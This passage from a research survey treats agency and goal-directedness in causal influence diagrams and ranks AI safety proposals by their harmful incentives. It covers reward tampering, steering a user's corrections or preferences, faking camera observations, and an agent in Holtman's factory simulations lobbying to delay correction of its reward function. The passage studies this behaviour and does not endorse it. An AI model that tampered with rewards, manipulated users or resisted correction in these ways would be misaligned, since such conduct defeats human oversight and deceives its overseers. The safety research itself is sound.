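The thermometer can therefore be any of the three types of node. Kenton and colleagues find each result reasonable in its context, since one can say that somebody chose a blueprint to get the right thermometer, or chose a thermometer to get correct readings. But the difference matters for a safety analysis. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse diagram, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility, so a means looks like a final goal. Someone who relied on this result would expect the mouse to keep going right even after the cheese had moved.

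*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to help argue that four conditions for agency each depend on a choice the observer makes. The conditions, taken from earlier work, are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", so an observer needs some further principle to call a goal meaningful.

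Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the thermometer example does not support a claim that strong. Once someone has fixed the variables, experiments determine the labels, and the three rows of the table do not contradict one another. They do show that "Is this system an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies the variables. They give no rule for choosing the variables, though they suggest that one could be based on how well a description predicts or explains behaviour.

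MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, find that whether a system is identified as an agent also depends on how the modeller labels variables. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. A modeller can draw the cheese's location either as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes or as a mechanism to which it adapts. The causal structure is the same, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies an agent only when the location is drawn as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the definition determines which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' best answer is that only a change to a mechanism lasts through all the runs from which the mouse learns. This answer works when learning and acting are clearly separate.

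Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether the test includes the process that created it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not change its behaviour, so it fails the test. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. A company that tested only the frozen policy could conclude that its product was not an agent, even though training had selected its actions for their effect on reward.

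Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things the analyst cares about, either because an agent could use them or because they are valuable in themselves. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and the variables should be logically independent, as Halpern and Hitchcock also require. The modeller should say which variables are mechanisms and distinguish utilities from things that are only useful for obtaining them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that how finely the modeller divides the variables may affect whether the procedure finds an agent, and leave this problem to future work.

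### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it pursues that function helps to predict what it does. Because a system can pursue a goal incompetently, they consider a range of hypothetical agents, from random to perfect. In a problem with one decision, the agent with competence $\beta$ picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility})$. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses among $n$ options, the score is

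$$\max_\beta\; E_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid pa(D)) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

which measures how much better the best-fitting agent $\pi_\beta$ predicts the decisions than random guessing would. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. One that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and avoidance is just as predictable.

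MEG doesn't require anyone to label mechanisms, but it depends only on what the system does in the situations it meets. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese, has learned that it is usually on the right, and always goes right. A clockwork toy that can only roll right would get the same score, 0.69. Kenton and colleagues' experiment would tell the two apart by moving the cheese and giving the mouse time to learn. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by calculating MEG after interventions.

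When the utility function is unknown, their algorithm searches for the one that gives the highest score. They tested both versions in a gridworld with 40 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility found |
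|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gives a lower score, because success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies would succeed. The search avoids the lower score by finding a narrower goal. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. An analyst who did not know the true reward would therefore conclude that the agent cared about those particular squares, although any of the four goal squares would have satisfied it.

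Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this problem is general. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they argue that no measure can separate such goals without precise definitions that would be impractical outside toy examples. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The gridworld result supports their point about how finely to define a goal. But a score for fit can still be useful for comparing a few specified goals, such as "maximise clicks" and "maximise clicks by changing opinions".

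MacDermott and colleagues agree that the choice of variables matters a great deal. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. If the system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. They also prove that if all of a system's influence on a target passes through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. This makes long-term goals easier to detect from their early stages, but it also means that a high score for a variable does not show whether the system pursues it as an end or only as a means.

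### Tests on language models

Language models pose a further difficulty, because a model may fail at a task through lack of ability rather than lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}.$$

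In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate one block's height. The researchers use its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured just as carefully. If random towers averaged 15 cm, simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16 cm, the model would score 0.5, because its average is halfway between the other two.

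They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

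These scores measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model is pursuing another goal, which a safety analyst would want to identify.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the causal test by changing what an action achieves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.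 In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The model thus adapted mostly but not completely, a result that is hard to classify with a yes-or-no test for agency. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They also trained a separate classifier to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed one, so many of them may have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the moves fitted the real maze slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. The evidence is also correlational, and altering the internal activity at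 single layers did not reliably change what the model did.

Psychologists use a related experiment, called outcome devaluation, on animals and people. After the subject has learned an action that earns a reward, the experimenter makes the reward worthless. The subject then stops if the action was goal-directed and continues if it was a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run this experiment on a language-model agent, either by setting the reward to zero without telling the agent or by telling it that the outcome is now worthless. The second version could reveal adaptation even in a model with frozen weights, because the model can respond to what it reads. According to the paper, an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about the process behind it.

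All these tests depend on finding a goal that explains behaviour, and there may not be one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes between attempts. It measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Errors that are mostly bias look like the pursuit of a wrong objective, while errors that are mostly variance resemble industrial accidents. In the paper's synthetic test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. If variance also dominated a deployed system's errors, a diagram with a single utility node would be a poor guide to its failures, even if the modeller had drawn every boundary correctly.

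## Ranking safety proposals when the diagram is uncertain

A developer can choose between two safety proposals without knowing which diagram is right if one proposal admits fewer harmful incentives than the other in every diagram a reasonable modeller might draw.

Making this precise takes three lists: the proposals, the harmful incentives and the reasonable diagrams. Let $H_g(P)$ be the set of harmful incentives that diagram $g$ admits for proposal $P$. Then $P$ *robustly beats* $Q$ if

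$$H_g(P) \subseteq H_g(Q) \quad \text{for every } g,$$

and the inclusion is strict for at least one $g$. If the two sets are equal in every diagram, the proposals tie. Otherwise they are unranked.

Comparing the sets of harmful incentives that two proposals admit gives only a partial order, because each set can contain an incentive that the other lacks. For example, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentives on later states and rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning admits, but creates one on the overseer's approval. If the list of harmful incentives covers only later states and rewards, MONA ranks as safer. If the list also includes manipulating the overseer's approval, neither ranks above the other, since ordinary reinforcement learning has no approval to manipulate. Counting incentives would give a complete ranking, but it would treat rewriting a reward function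 as no worse than asking the user too many questions.

Adding a diagram to the list can remove the ranking between two proposals or turn a tie into a ranking, but it can never rank a pair that was already unranked.

Each $g$ describes one possible world, and the modeller has to draw that world once for every proposal. Suppose outsiders can read the corrections that a user sends to an AI system. A modeller who adds an arrow for this only to the diagram of the proposal whose inventors worried about it will make the other proposals look safer than they are.

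### Two designs that learn what the user wants

Earlier sections covered standard reinforcement learning and two agents that score future states with their current reward function, one that considers how later changes to the function will alter its behaviour and one that ignores this. Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering also analyses two designs in which the agent learns the reward function. Both are meant to be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the agent's actions do not change the expected result of the learning process.

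A **direct learning** agent tries to maximise the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ and treats data $D_t$ from the user as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one example. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues contrast direct learning with reward modelling, where the user's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback data, so an agent can change its reward by changing the feedback. Under direct learning, the preferences determine the reward directly, so falsified data would only mislead the agent.

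The weakness of direct learning is that the agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the resulting rewards, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relates to them. The designer has to specify that relationship. Suppose, in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, that the agent starts out 20% confident that the user wants diamonds and not rocks, and otherwise believes the reverse. The user says "diamonds" and is always right, but the designer has described the user as right 70% of the time. The agent's confidence in diamonds rises to

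$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37.$$

Its expected score is still higher for delivering the two rocks (about 0.53 per time step) than for delivering the diamond (about −0.26). It would have obeyed only if the designer had put the user's reliability above 80%.

A **counterfactual reward function** agent avoids this problem by predicting what the implemented reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. It then maximises that function in the real world. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then give +1 for the diamond and −1 for each rock. Under that function, delivering the diamond scores 1, delivering everything scores −1, and flipping the tiles does not change either score.

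This works only if the user makes corrections the same way in the real and imagined worlds, and if the agent can learn how the user makes them. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

### Five proposals in three worlds

The list of harms consists of two incentives, both concerning the *correction channel*, which is the record through which the user's wishes reach the agent. The channel is the data $D_2$ in direct learning and the implemented reward function $\Theta_2$ in the other four designs.

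- **Steering**: the agent gains from what the channel contains.
- **Probing**: the agent gains from what the channel reveals.

The paths from the channel to rewards show whether the graph allows steering or only probing. It allows steering if a path reaches a reward without passing through the agent's own later actions. It also allows steering if a path passes through a later action that serves a different objective, since the channel then determines what that action is for. If every path passes through later actions that serve the same objective, a result in the reward tampering paper shows that the agent can gain only by probing, which means making the channel more informative about something else.

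In the baseline world, all the assumptions about missing arrows hold. With two actions, the cells are as follows.

- Standard reinforcement learning has the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, which is steering. The agent also sees $\Theta_2$ before its second action, and $\Theta_2$ helps to predict the reward function at the next step, so probing is possible too.
- The agent that considers changes has the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta_1)$. Its second action serves $\Theta_2$, so this is steering. It has no reason to probe, because nothing that $\Theta_2$ reveals about the user affects the next state or the score.
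- The agent that ignores changes has no path from $\Theta_2$ to a reward.
- Direct learning has the path $A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta_*)$. Both actions serve $\Theta_*$, so this is probing.
- The counterfactual agent has the same path with $\Theta_2$ in place of $D_2$ and the predicted reward function in place of $\Theta_*$. This is also probing.

If the channel is not private and something in the environment reacts to it, every diagram gains an arrow from the channel to $S_3$. This creates a path from $A_1$ through the channel and $S_3$ to a reward, so all five proposals admit steering. Under direct learning, for example, a supplier might read the user's messages and deliver whatever they mention. The agent could then gain by influencing what the user writes.

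In the final case, privacy holds again, but the user's preferences also affect events, so the channel carries information about how the state will change. This adds the arrow $\Theta_* \to S_3$. For the reasons given earlier, the agent that considers changes gains a reason to probe and the agent that ignores them does not. The two learning designs could already have a reason to probe, but they can now use the channel to learn about future events as well as the user's wishes.

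| Proposal | Baseline | Channel not private | Channel informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Steering, probing | Steering, probing | Steering, probing |
| Current reward function, considers changes | Steering | Steering | Steering, probing |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | None | Steering | None |
| Direct learning | Probing | Steering, probing | Probing |
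| Counterfactual reward function | Probing | Steering, probing | Probing |

The agent that ignores changes robustly beats the other four, and all four alternatives robustly beat standard reinforcement learning. Direct learning and the counterfactual design tie. Neither can be ranked against the agent that considers changes, because the order reverses depending on the channel. That agent has fewer incentives than the learning designs when the channel is not private, and more when it is informative.

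Some orderings become ties when only one world is considered. Without privacy, the two current-reward-function agents tie, and the learning designs tie with standard reinforcement learning. For a developer who is sure that outsiders will react to the channel, the table therefore shows no safety benefit from the learning designs over standard reinforcement learning.

The third assumption from the earlier section, that reward functions score states and not later reward functions, holds throughout. It is about the objective the designer writes, not the environment the system runs in, so dropping it would mean ranking different proposals.

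The choice of harms affects the ranking as much as the choice of arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent's wish for more information will often be desirable, because it means the agent is trying to learn its task, but that it could also lead the agent to interrogate its user by force. If probing is not counted as a harm, direct learning, the counterfactual design and the agent that ignores changes tie for first among the five proposals, and the other two tie behind them.

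Splitting an incentive can also undo a ranking. Standard reinforcement learning gains by changing the reward function to one that gives more reward, while the agent that considers changes gains, in the baseline world, by keeping the function as it is. If these are separate harms, the two proposals are unranked. Leaving them unranked seems right to both methodological purists and practical designers only if one knows how good the initial function is, because that determines whether preserving it is protection or obstruction.

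### What the graph leaves out

The table labels an incentive "steering" whatever its size, so large and small incentives appear equally important. In the gridworld, the best tampering plan raises a standard agent's reward from 1 to 3 per time step. Suppose a passer-by can read the tiles and, 1% of the time, responds to a flipped tile by carrying an extra rock to the goal area. The agent that ignores changes still values rocks at +1, so it can gain 0.01 per time step by flipping the tile, and the table labels this incentive "steering" too.

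The graph can also fail to show a safety mechanism. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. Its initial reward function gives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people change the function so that each petrol car gives a reward of −2, but each lobbying action delays this change by $L$ steps.

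Without lobbying, the agent earns 20 per step for six steps and 10 per step for nineteen, a total of 310. If $L = 1$, nineteen lobbying actions delay the change until the factory closes, and the agent earns 462. Neither total includes Holtman's discounting of later rewards.

Holtman's safety layer adds a balancing term to the reward. When people change the reward function, the agent receives the difference between what it could have expected under the old function and what it can expect under the new one. Here the difference is $380 - 190 = 190$, which brings the agent's total to 500, the same as if nobody had changed the function. Each lobbying action now lowers its reward by 2 and gains it nothing. In simulations with eight values of $L$ from 0 to 5, the agent lobbied whenever $L$ was above 0 without the layer, and never lobbied with it.

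Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the layer and found that the diagram also fitted the agent without the layer. The balancing term is part of the function that computes the reward from its parents, and it neither adds nor removes arrows. Both agents have a path from their actions through the input terminal to the reward, so they tie under the definition of robust ranking.

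A different diagram can distinguish them. Holtman later defined a safer paperclip agent with separate learning and planning worlds, and it behaves exactly like the agent with the safety layer. In its planning world, the terminal's later signals have no path to the reward. The same behaviour therefore gets a "maybe" from one diagram and a "no" from the other.

But the clearer diagram does not guarantee good behaviour either. In a second version of the factory, people who see the agent still building petrol cars after the change will attack the factory and disable its petrol machinery. The agent with the safety layer plans as if its reward function will never change, so it expects to build petrol cars until people attack. Delaying the change would delay the attack. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied for a delay when $L$ was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when it was at most 0.3 or at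 least 1. The missing path does not prevent this because it covers only the signal from the terminal, and the lobbying works through people, who remain part of the environment.

Planning as if the reward function will never change causes problems that a list of harmful incentives does not include. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent stops production to build extra petrol capacity just before its reward function changes, then never uses that capacity. In a further simulation, it skips maintenance on the electric machinery, which breaks soon after the agent starts to need it. Holtman fixes the maintenance problem by adding a penalty to the reward function. The top-ranked agent, which ignores changes, plans the same way, whereas the learning designs can prepare for several possible reward functions. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in an agent that learns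 its reward function but ignores possible changes to the learning process, so the user can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

### Methods that use numbers

Decision analysts have long asked how far the numbers in an influence diagram can move before the best strategy changes. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) computes that range for a chosen number in a complete influence diagram, with its probabilities and utilities, and shows how the value of the decision problem changes over the range. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012) adds ways to compare strategies, to vary the decision-maker's attitude to risk and to value a perfect hedge, without re-solving the whole problem each time.

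These methods could separate Holtman's two agents, because they use the function inside the reward node. Holtman's simulations are in effect a brute-force sensitivity analysis that varies lobbying power. The formal methods were built for ordinary decision problems, and no published work appears to use them to rank AI safety proposals. The second factory shows one danger of using them this way. A designer who started from $L = 0.2$ and found that the agent did not lobby at any nearby value might conclude that lobbying power was not a concern, although the agent does lobby at $L = 0.5$.

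A missing arrow calls for a different method, since the analyst may have no number to vary. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) asks how much of the population an assumption may fail for, rather than whether it holds. The analyst supplies a causal model whose variables take a limited number of values, data, the causal effect of interest, the assumptions to relax, and an upper limit $\theta$ on the share of cases in which each may fail. The method then computes the narrowest range for the effect that the data and remaining assumptions justify. It also gives a *robustness value*, the smallest $\theta$ at which one can no longer tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

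The method can relax assumptions such as the absence of a direct arrow between two variables. Duarte's example comes from research on whether voting is habit-forming. Researchers send some people a message encouraging them to vote in one election, then check whether those people vote in the next. They assume that the message affects the second vote only through the first, which is false for anyone who remembers the message and votes in the second election because of it.

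A simplified case shows what this could offer a safety analyst. Suppose tests in an isolated environment show that tampering lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 in every episode, on a scale from 0 to 1. After deployment, a missing arrow may turn out to exist in up to a share $\theta$ of episodes, and there tampering could raise the reward by as much as 1. The average effect of tampering is then at most

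$$-0.1(1-\theta) + \theta = -0.1 + 1.1\theta,$$

which becomes positive once $\theta$ exceeds $1/11$. The robustness value is about 9%. This is more informative than saying that the conclusion is one arrow away from reversal.

Duarte applies the method to voter turnout and to the effect of education on voting in the Brexit referendum, not to AI systems. It would be hard to use for safety proposals for two reasons. Many proposals have no deployed system to supply data, and an average over episodes is reassuring only if the agent cannot tell in which episodes the arrow exists. An agent that can tell could tamper in the 1% of cases with the arrow and behave well in the rest, so a low share of violations gives little protection against a capable optimiser.

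The third approach puts the uncertainty about the graph inside the model, using games in which players have private beliefs about the causal graph. Vonk and colleagues call these causal Bayesian games. The analyst supplies the possible graphs, the players' payoffs in each, and the players' beliefs about the graphs and about one another. The solution is a set of strategies in which every player does as well as possible given those beliefs. In their worked example, a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a potential attacker knows how strongly the defender could retaliate, while the attacker is certain that it does not know. In the equilibrium they report, the attacker does not attack and the defender does not commit to retaliate.

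Vonk and colleagues do not apply these games to AI safety, and their definition would exclude many of the cases that matter there. It allows no direct causal path from one player's decision to another's, so it would exclude a case where an overseer reads an AI system's report before approving a project. Solving one of these games also predicts only what players with particular beliefs will do. To rank proposals, a developer would have to solve a separate game for each one and then compare the harm. The result could change with the players' beliefs, which a robust ranking does not use.

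### Whether agreement between diagrams is evidence

Checking a conclusion in several diagrams is a form of what philosophers of science call robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins defended the method in 1966 for models that are all known to simplify. His slogan, quoted in *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010), was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

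Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not an observation of the world. If one of the models is known to be true, a result they all share must be true. But if nobody knows whether any of them is true, they may agree only because they share a false assumption. Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2005) with a more careful account of what robustness analysis can deliver. The modeller looks for the structure that the agreeing models share and states a *robust theorem*, that the result will tend to follow wherever that structure exists. Whether the structure exists in a particular case is a separate question. Houkes and Vaesen are more cautious, arguing in *Robust!* that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models.

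The first row of the table is the same for all three diagrams because it reflects a robust theorem in Weisberg's sense. If an agent can change its reward function and the new function computes its reward, the graph admits steering, whatever other arrows it has. The proof needs only those two arrows, so one diagram is enough to establish the result, and the agreement of the other two adds no further support.

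The top ranking of the agent that ignores changes is more vulnerable to Orzack and Sober's objection. The three worlds differ only in two arrows. They all assume, for example, that the agent cannot change what the user wants and that the reward function takes the true state of the world as input. Everitt and colleagues drop the second assumption later in their paper. There, the agent and its reward function receive a camera view of only four tiles of the gridworld, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area.

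Relaxing each assumption separately gives two more worlds. The second needs a new harm, **faking**, for gaining by corrupting what the reward function sees:

| Proposal | Agent can change the user's preferences | Reward function sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Steering, probing | Steering, probing, faking |
| Current reward function, considers changes | Steering | Steering, faking |
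| Current reward function, ignores changes | None | Faking |
| Direct learning | Steering, probing | Probing |
| Counterfactual reward function | Probing | Probing, faking |

In the first of these worlds, "steering" includes changing the user's preferences. If direct learning scores each state by what the user wants at the time, it gains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_* \to R_2$, and the agent can get more reward by giving the user tastes that are easier to satisfy. The counterfactual agent's actions do not affect its reward function, because it uses the one that would have resulted from the safe policy.

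In the second, a direct learner has no incentive to fake its observations, because its reward in the diagram depends on the true state, which taping a picture to the lens does not change. However, it needs a good model of how observations relate to the state. The other four designs apply a reward function to the observations, so each has a path from the agent's action through the corrupted observation to the reward.

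Adding these worlds to the original three changes two results. The agent that ignores changes no longer beats direct learning, because in a new world its only incentive is to fake, while direct learning's only incentive is to probe. Direct learning and the counterfactual design no longer tie, because each has fewer incentives than the other in one of the new worlds. The agent that ignores changes still beats the remaining three proposals, and all four alternatives still beat standard reinforcement learning.

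A designer could try to restore the lost ranking by changing the proposal. Everitt and colleagues, following an idea Bill Hibbard published in 2012, suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own camera has no reason to believe that the picture is a diamond. This protection holds only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may gain reward by entering a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success.
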